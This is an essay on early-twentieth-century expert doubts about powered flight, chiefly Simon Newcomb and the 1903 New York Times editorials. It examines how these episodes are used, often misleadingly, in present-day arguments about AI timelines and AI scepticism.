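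In his 1901 essay, two years before the Wrights flew, Newcomb wrote that even with a new metal or force "we could not expect one to do more than carry its owner". This is the closest match to Clarke's story about the passenger. The story's timing is also misleading, since Newcomb's known concession came nearly five years after Kitty Hawk, and he reprinted his case against flight in between. Clarke may have had another remark in mind, perhaps from a newspaper interview. Otherwise, he seems to have combined Newcomb's 1901 and 1908 opinions and dated both to when news of the Wrights' flight arrived.

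### The Times editorial of 9 October 1903

After Langley's first failure, The New York Times ran the headline *Flying Machine Fiasco*. The next day, 69 days before the Wrights flew, the paper published an editorial called *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*.

The writer began by making fun of Charles Manly, the assistant who had been aboard. Manly had worn a cork jacket, the writer said, "doubtless because cork is a good non-conductor" and would keep him warm in the upper atmosphere. The machine went into the river with a "plunk", and Manly came up wet, smiling and sure that the principle was right.

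The writer then made a serious argument. He assumed that Langley's mathematics was correct and blamed the failure on construction. No workshop can build a machine exactly to the designer's calculations. Most machines work despite the difference, but he thought that any flying machine other than a balloon would need more accuracy than mechanics could achieve. This was a reasonable worry, although it overlooked how much a pilot with good controls can correct in the air.

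A bird that needs to fly, he then argued, keeps trying until it can, and so helps its own evolution along, whereas a machine's materials are passive. If a bird with rudimentary wings takes a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings takes ten thousand, he reasoned, then mathematicians and mechanics working continuously might produce a real flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". He gave no reason for multiplying both bird figures by a thousand. He added that someone would meanwhile have to eliminate "such little drawbacks and embarrassments" as the relation between weight and strength in materials.

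The number is surely a joke. The writer introduces the first bird figure with "say" and the result with "it might be assumed", and he makes the result conditional on engineers abolishing a property of matter. But he seems to have been serious about the opinion behind the joke. He called Langley's failure "not unexpected" and ended by suggesting that the effort might be put to better use. So the editorial is good evidence that someone at the Times thought work on flying machines was a waste of time, but not that he expected it to take a million years.

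By contrast, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, in Scientific American, fully praised Langley for an earnest attempt and pointed out that no scientist succeeds in every experiment.

### The December editorial, and how the stories merged

The Times published a second editorial on 10 December, two days after Langley's machine had failed again, advising him to stop. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky*, the writer hoped that Langley would not put "his substantial greatness as a scientist in further peril", and said that life was short and that he could serve humanity far better in other ways. The passage contains no numbers or jokes, which makes it better evidence of what the paper thought than the first editorial. The Wrights flew a week later, but the advice to Langley was not obviously bad. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*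 concedes that his machine was a fiasco, and says that it barely flew even after the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later.

Newcomb's essay appeared between the two editorials and, like them, was prompted by Langley's trial, but it had little else in common with them. Newcomb signed it, did not mock Langley, and argued mainly from the way weight increases with size. He made an impossibility claim, a claim that something cannot be done, and limited it to known materials and forces. The October editorial has the form of a timing forecast, a claim about when something will be done, although its proviso brings it close to a prediction that flight would never come. If its figure is taken seriously, it put flight vastly later than Newcomb did. He thought in 1903 that people would quite likely discover the means to fly between continents within the century.

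People were telling the two stories together by January 2000. Searcher's *The Millennium Issue* (2000) lists failed predictions, and under the heading for airplanes it includes the December editorial, an attack on flying machines by Rear Admiral George Melville of the US Navy, and Newcomb's passage on landing. *Historical Perspective* also pairs Newcomb with the December editorial, so both use the Times's sober advice rather than its joke.

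People often quote the October editorial without mentioning Newcomb, and they tend to shorten it. Appell (2011) reports a version from a talk at a conference on space elevators. It begins with the "ridiculous fiasco", leaves out nearly everything between that phrase and the million years, and ends before the proviso. The speaker paired it with Orville Wright's diary entry for the same day, "We started assembly today." Without the editorial's arithmetic about birds, a reader can't tell how the writer got his number or that he was joking. Now I Know's *A Million Years, Give or Take* does quote the arithmetic, but it still calls the result a prediction and attributes it to the editors' certainty that Langley was bound to fail. The headline of Funnell (2025), *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*, omits even the word "might".

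## What the episode can show about expert doubt and AI

Newcomb's case alone can't show that today's eminent doubters deserve little weight when they say that machines will never think, or not for a very long time. People who use it to argue this are right that a leading scientist said nobody was likely to build a man-carrying flying machine with known means, and that two bicycle makers flew one eight weeks later. But this is only one case, and it isn't obvious what it is an example of.

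### Clarke's diagnosis

Clarke spent two chapters of *Profiles of the Future* (1962) on failed prophecies and divided them into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the prophet has all the relevant facts but cannot see where they lead. In a failure of imagination, he reasons correctly from the available facts but makes no allowance for a vital one that is still undiscovered. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) includes the chapter on failures of nerve and also covers failures of imagination. Clarke's example of the second kind is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemistry of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements by their light, later made that routine.

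Clarke classed Newcomb's error as a failure of nerve rather than of imagination, since Newcomb had allowed that a discovery such as the neutralization of gravity might make flight practical. Cayley, Chanute and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics, and Clarke thought Newcomb "simply lacked the courage to face those facts".

Clarke's charge that Newcomb's nerve failed seems unfair, or at least unproven. Clarke also says that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, which is a different fault. Newcomb seems not to have looked up Lilienthal's figures for curved wings, and nothing in his essays suggests that he knew them and refused to accept what they implied.

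Another of Clarke's examples is closer to Newcomb's error. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed an acceleration so low that the rocket would waste most of its fuel working against gravity. Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, had published better results years before. Newcomb's arithmetic was also correct, but he assumed that a larger flying machine would fly no faster than a smaller one.

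Clarke generalized his examples into a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. The law fits flight in 1903, when Langley, at 69, thought it possible and Newcomb, at 68, argued against it. But "very probably" is a claim about how often such denials are wrong, and Clarke's collection of wrong denials can't establish that rate.

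### Uses in arguments about AI

The most direct use of Newcomb's name is a joke prize that the AI researchers Pat Hayes and Ken Ford announced in *The Simon Newcomb Awards* (1995). It was to be given annually for the silliest published argument against AI, with a statuette called a Simon. Hayes and Ford particularly wanted winners who were eminent in other fields and confident because they did not know the subject. The first winners were the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, the mathematician Roger Penrose and the psychologist Joseph Rychlak. In *The 1996 Simon Newcomb Award*, Ford and Hayes (1996) called Newcomb's proofs ingenious, convincing to many contemporaries and "utterly wrong".

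Penrose had argued from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true sentences unproved. He said that a mathematician can see that such a sentence is true, and so cannot be following an algorithm. Hayes and Ford replied that this argument works only if the mathematician is consistent and can also see the truth of every true mathematical sentence. They said Penrose had defended the claim of consistency by saying that mathematicians are in direct contact with a world of mathematical ideas, and had merely asserted the other claim. Their reply is good, but it does not depend on Newcomb's example.

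Searle is a stranger choice, because his Chinese room argument already grants that the machine performs well. In it, a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols gives sensible answers without understanding Chinese, and Searle concludes that a computer running a program need not understand anything either. A flight could prove Newcomb wrong, but no performance by a computer would settle the matter with Searle. The same is true of some recent denials. Dorf on Law's *What If Intelligence Cannot Be Created Artificially (I Ask Innocently)?* (2026) maintains that AI "is not in fact intelligent" and simply pulls information from everywhere. That is mainly a claim about what the systems are, with no date or task by which to judge it.

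Writers on when AI will arrive often use flight as an example, but they do not need Newcomb. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2017 that no clear alarm would precede artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. His essay cites the Wrights and later disbelief in flight, but not Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also draws lessons from the Wright brothers, according to Aaronson's review of the same title. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, builds an argument on the invention of the aeroplane without mentioning Newcomb. Yudkowsky wanted to show how little even the people closest to an invention can tell about when it will arrive, and Newcomb is a poor example of that.

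Sceptics of AI also use the history of flight. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine forming a belief about flight around 1900 from the available evidence. Centuries of attempts had failed, Lilienthal was dead, and scientists of Newcomb's standing were against it. The American scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out in 1888 that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly. Felin and Holweg conclude that "no rational Bayesian" (someone who adjusts beliefs in proportion to the evidence) should have believed in flight. The Wrights believed in it anyway, worked out which problems they had to solve, and ran experiments that produced the missing data. Felin and Holweg argue that a language model trained on the writings of the time would have repeated the majority view.

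Felin and Holweg admit to having chosen the example "opportunistically", and it supports their argument less than they think. By 1903 the evidence included thousands of successful glides and Langley's powered models of 1896. A count of opinions might have favoured Newcomb, but the trials gave good reason to side with Chanute. The Wrights' confidence therefore went less far beyond the data than the argument requires. Felin and Holweg also said that a language model could not solve new problems or generate new knowledge, though they limited this claim to AI as it then was. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that were open when they wrote.

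The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the comparison with flight more carefully. He likens deep learning, the method behind current AI, to the early aeroplane, and expects it to improve and eventually to look quaint. But in his analogy human-level intelligence "lies on the Moon", and improving aeroplanes will not get anyone there unless someone invents something like a rocket. Like Newcomb, Brooks claims that known means will not be enough and that success depends on a new discovery. Newcomb was wrong about flying machines, but a person in 1903 who said that no improved aeroplane would reach the Moon would have been right. So the resemblance to Newcomb's claim is no reason to reject Brooks's. To support his claim, Brooks needs to show that current methods lack something essential, as an aeroplane lacks any means of flying where there is no air.

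### Was he an expert?

Newcomb was an expert on the motions of the planets. Clarke wrote that scientists at the beginning of the century were almost unanimous that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, but Langley, Bell and Chanute were all working on it. If anything, the episode favours listening to people who know the subject over famous people who don't. Hayes and Ford accepted this when they went looking for outsiders. The episode gives little support for dismissing an AI researcher's doubts about AI.

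Clarke's example of Ernest Rutherford is a better case of a specialist being wrong. Rutherford did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, but he made fun of the idea of harnessing its energy. The first chain reaction came five years after his death. But *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay on the examples used by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that Leo Szilard's idea for releasing that energy was connected with Rutherford's dismissal of it, so their timing was not just a coincidence. The essay also raises the possibility that Rutherford did not fully mean what he said, and wanted to keep attention away from something dangerous. A commenter replied that a forecast which provokes its own refutation makes technology look even less predictable, and the essay's author largely agreed.

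### Failed denials and forgotten ones

Newcomb also denied that explosions could bring rain, and nobody quotes that denial because it was correct. In the 1901 essay, he recalled that Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to bring down rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Scientists who called the attempt absurd were ridiculed, while more cautious people thought it worth trying even if the chances were small. Newcomb sided with the scientists. He wrote that nobody would propose using dynamite to raise the tide in New York Harbor whenever a large ship had to leave, and that bringing moist air to a dry field was the same kind of problem.

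Newcomb's argument against making rain with explosions was better than his argument against flight. He pointed out that rain requires a supply of moist air in the right condition, which the explosions did not provide, and compared the plan to running an engine without fuel. He never showed in the same way that known engines and wings could not supply what flight requires.

He was also 66 and distinguished, so the rainmaking case counts against Clarke's law. *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* mentions other cases, including scientists' doubts about Uri Geller, who claimed to bend spoons with his mind. People rarely retell correct denials like these, because nothing happens afterwards.

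The effect on the argument is easy to calculate. Suppose that scientists have made a thousand confident denials about technology. If 1% failed, there are ten embarrassing stories to choose from, and if half failed, there are five hundred. A writer looking for four good stories will find them either way. In Bayesian terms,

new odds = old odds × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

where H₁ is the hypothesis that experts' denials usually fail, H₂ is the hypothesis that they seldom do, and E is the writer's discovery of four failures. Both probabilities of E are close to 1, so the ratio is too, and the odds barely move. *Failures in technology forecasting* makes this objection to the cases that Ord and Yudkowsky use. Four denials drawn at random, all of them failures, would be strong evidence.

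Kokotajlo replied in the comments on that essay that hand-picked examples can still be informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been about a hundred really important technologies, and two of them, aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies do so. This is a fair reply, and it doesn't depend on finding every case. But if the historian Roger Bilstein is right that many people around 1900 expected aeroplanes, flight doesn't belong on the list and the minimum falls to 1%. Kokotajlo's figure is also for surprise in general, not for how often an expert who denies something turns out to be wrong.

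### Perpetual motion

*The Impossible Flying Machine*, the web page that wrongly credits Newcomb with examples about spiders and ostriches, belongs to a site about Johann Bessler's wheel, an eighteenth-century machine that supposedly turned forever. The page accepts Newcomb's physics and says the Wrights essentially met his demand for a new material or force by using principles of aerodynamics that were "completely unknown" to physics. This account suits a believer in perpetual motion, because Bessler's wheel would also require physics to be wrong or badly incomplete. But the Wrights broke no physical law, and physicists had known for two centuries that the force of air on a surface grows with the square of its speed.

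William Beaty drew a broader lesson in 1999. According to the mailing-list post *Newcomb's paper*, he held that Newcomb had disproved flying machines just as "any modern skeptic would", and that no disproof by theory and reasoning alone is completely trustworthy. That is true, but it gives no reason to think a particular disproof is bad, and it could be used to defend any proposal equally well.

Advocates of rockets made the same appeal to flight and were right. In 1935 P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, published a book on space travel that asked readers to remember how impossible flight had once seemed. The astronomer Richard Woolley, reviewing it in Nature the next year, called the idea essentially impracticable and said that such an analogy "may be misleading". Fabius Maximus reproduces Clarke's gleeful account of the episode, which ends with Woolley calling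 space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before Sputnik. Woolley was badly wrong about rockets, which calculations by Goddard and the Russian Konstantin Tsiolkovsky could have shown but an analogy with flight could not. Bessler's supporters have the same analogy but no such calculations. Their machine also conflicts with the conservation of energy, which applies to every design, whereas Newcomb's law about size applied only to copies of one design.

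Newcomb had anticipated this kind of argument. He complained in 1901 that optimists met every objection with "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", and rightly said that this was not a sound inference.

### "Impossible" and "not for fifty years"

Most arguments about AI today concern dates, and Wilbur Wright made the remark from the history of flight that is most useful for them. Aviation Quotations traces it to a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. He confessed that in 1901 he had told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". They flew two years later, and he said the shock had made him avoid predictions ever since.

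This forecast was only about timing, since Wilbur granted that people would fly. He was also working on the problem and had better information than almost anyone. *Overconfident Pessimism* suggests that he was "zoomed in" on the difficulties and took his failure to see a solution as evidence that one was far away. It suggests that computer scientists do the same when they agree that the future is hard to predict and then say confidently that a difficult technology is more than fifty years off.

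The remark has weaknesses as evidence. Wilbur made it once, in private, and recalled it seven years later in a celebratory speech. He may have been discouraged that day, or he may have improved the story for his audience. According to *Failures in technology forecasting*, such a remark probably doesn't reveal much about forecasts that experts publish after some thought. Chanute published a forecast of that kind in 1900, and the date he gave was too early. So two of the best-informed people in the field were wrong in opposite directions, though Wilbur was off by far more.

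A vague phrase can also hide a usable forecast. Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" a few years before he produced one, and people now quote him alongside Wilbur Wright. But when someone asked Fermi what he meant, he said 10%. Events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so he may not have been wrong. Newcomb was "reluctant to say yes" in 1903 and claimed to have demonstrated his case in 1906, but he never gave a number, so nobody can say what odds he would have accepted in either year.

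### Birds and brains

Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and many people now say that brains similarly show that a physical system can be intelligent. Newcomb accepted the point about birds, writing in 1901 that an exact working model of a bird, no heavier than the original, would fly like one. His objection, like LeConte's, was that no bird as heavy as a man could fly. The brain is a better precedent because it already has the abilities that AI researchers want to reproduce, whereas birds did not show that a machine could carry a person. But the brain shows only that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent, not that people can find such an arrangement soon or with the computers they have.

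Kokotajlo tries to derive a date from the comparison. He imagines an optimist in the late nineteenth century who predicts flying machines within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A doubter answers that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed an enormous number of trials. Kokotajlo then plots engines by date and finds that the Wrights' engine came close to bird muscle on this measure. His modern optimist expects something similar once computers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

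He argues that the complexity of brains is almost no evidence that AI is difficult, because evolution would have made them complicated and efficient even if a larger, cruder design could do the same work. His main conclusion is that a doubter would therefore have to name a property that AI needs and that researchers will not find soon. This is a good demand, and Newcomb's remarks about muscle would not have met it, since an aeroplane doesn't need muscle.

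The claim that engines determined when people first flew is less secure. Ader's steam engine of 1897 may have given more power per pound than the Wrights' petrol engine, but his machine failed because it lacked balance. Kokotajlo can reply that engines determined the decade, even if insight determined who flew first, and that a six-year gap is small enough to fit this account. But it is hard to tell from one invention whether this is a rule or a coincidence. He himself calls the precedent weak evidence and would like someone to study other attempts to build what nature had already produced.

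Ken Ford, the co-founder of the Newcomb prize, draws a different lesson. Ford (2019) argues that early inventors went wrong by copying feathers and flapping, and that others succeeded by asking about lift and stability. The resulting laws apply to any wing, natural or artificial. He thinks laws of thought may likewise apply to both people and machines, and that the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person, led AI researchers astray just as copying birds did early inventors. But the laws of aerodynamics are known and can be checked, while a general science of thought is still mostly a hope.

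### Forecasts about AI itself

AI has its own history of forecasts, and some of the worst were too optimistic. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, saying in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon later won the Nobel prize in economics, and unlike Newcomb he was writing about his own subject. He was not eligible for Hayes and Ford's Simon Newcomb Award, because its rules excluded silly arguments from within AI. Mind Matters' *AI Is Still a Delusion* (2024) uses his failed forecast to cast doubt on AI in general, which is no better than using Newcomb's mistake to dismiss doubts about AI.

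Collections of dated forecasts are more useful than anecdotes, but they have gaps too. *AI timeline predictions* plots the date of each prediction against the number of years until AI was expected. It finds that people kept expecting AI in about the same number of years, no matter how many earlier predicted dates had passed. It also notes that many people in the early days of computing said AI was impossible. These people most resembled Newcomb, but the plot leaves them out because they gave no date. It therefore makes early forecasters look more hopeful than they were as a group.

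Surveys of researchers avoid some of this because they ask everyone the same question. Hunter, in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047, which shortened the expected wait from 38 years to 24 and suggests that progress had surprised the researchers. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In an earlier survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply, and got an answer of 44 years. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and got 121. Quoting one of these numbers as the view of the experts makes it sound much firmer than it is.

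Experts can also disagree with each other, as they might about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. One specialist might expect no proof in his lifetime, with or without AI, while another thinks one is close. Both would be forecasting when a proof will come, and neither would be calling it impossible. Newcomb's example gives no reason to prefer the hopeful specialist, just as Simon's gives no reason to prefer the doubtful one. It would be more useful to know which missing step each has in mind and how their earlier forecasts turned out.
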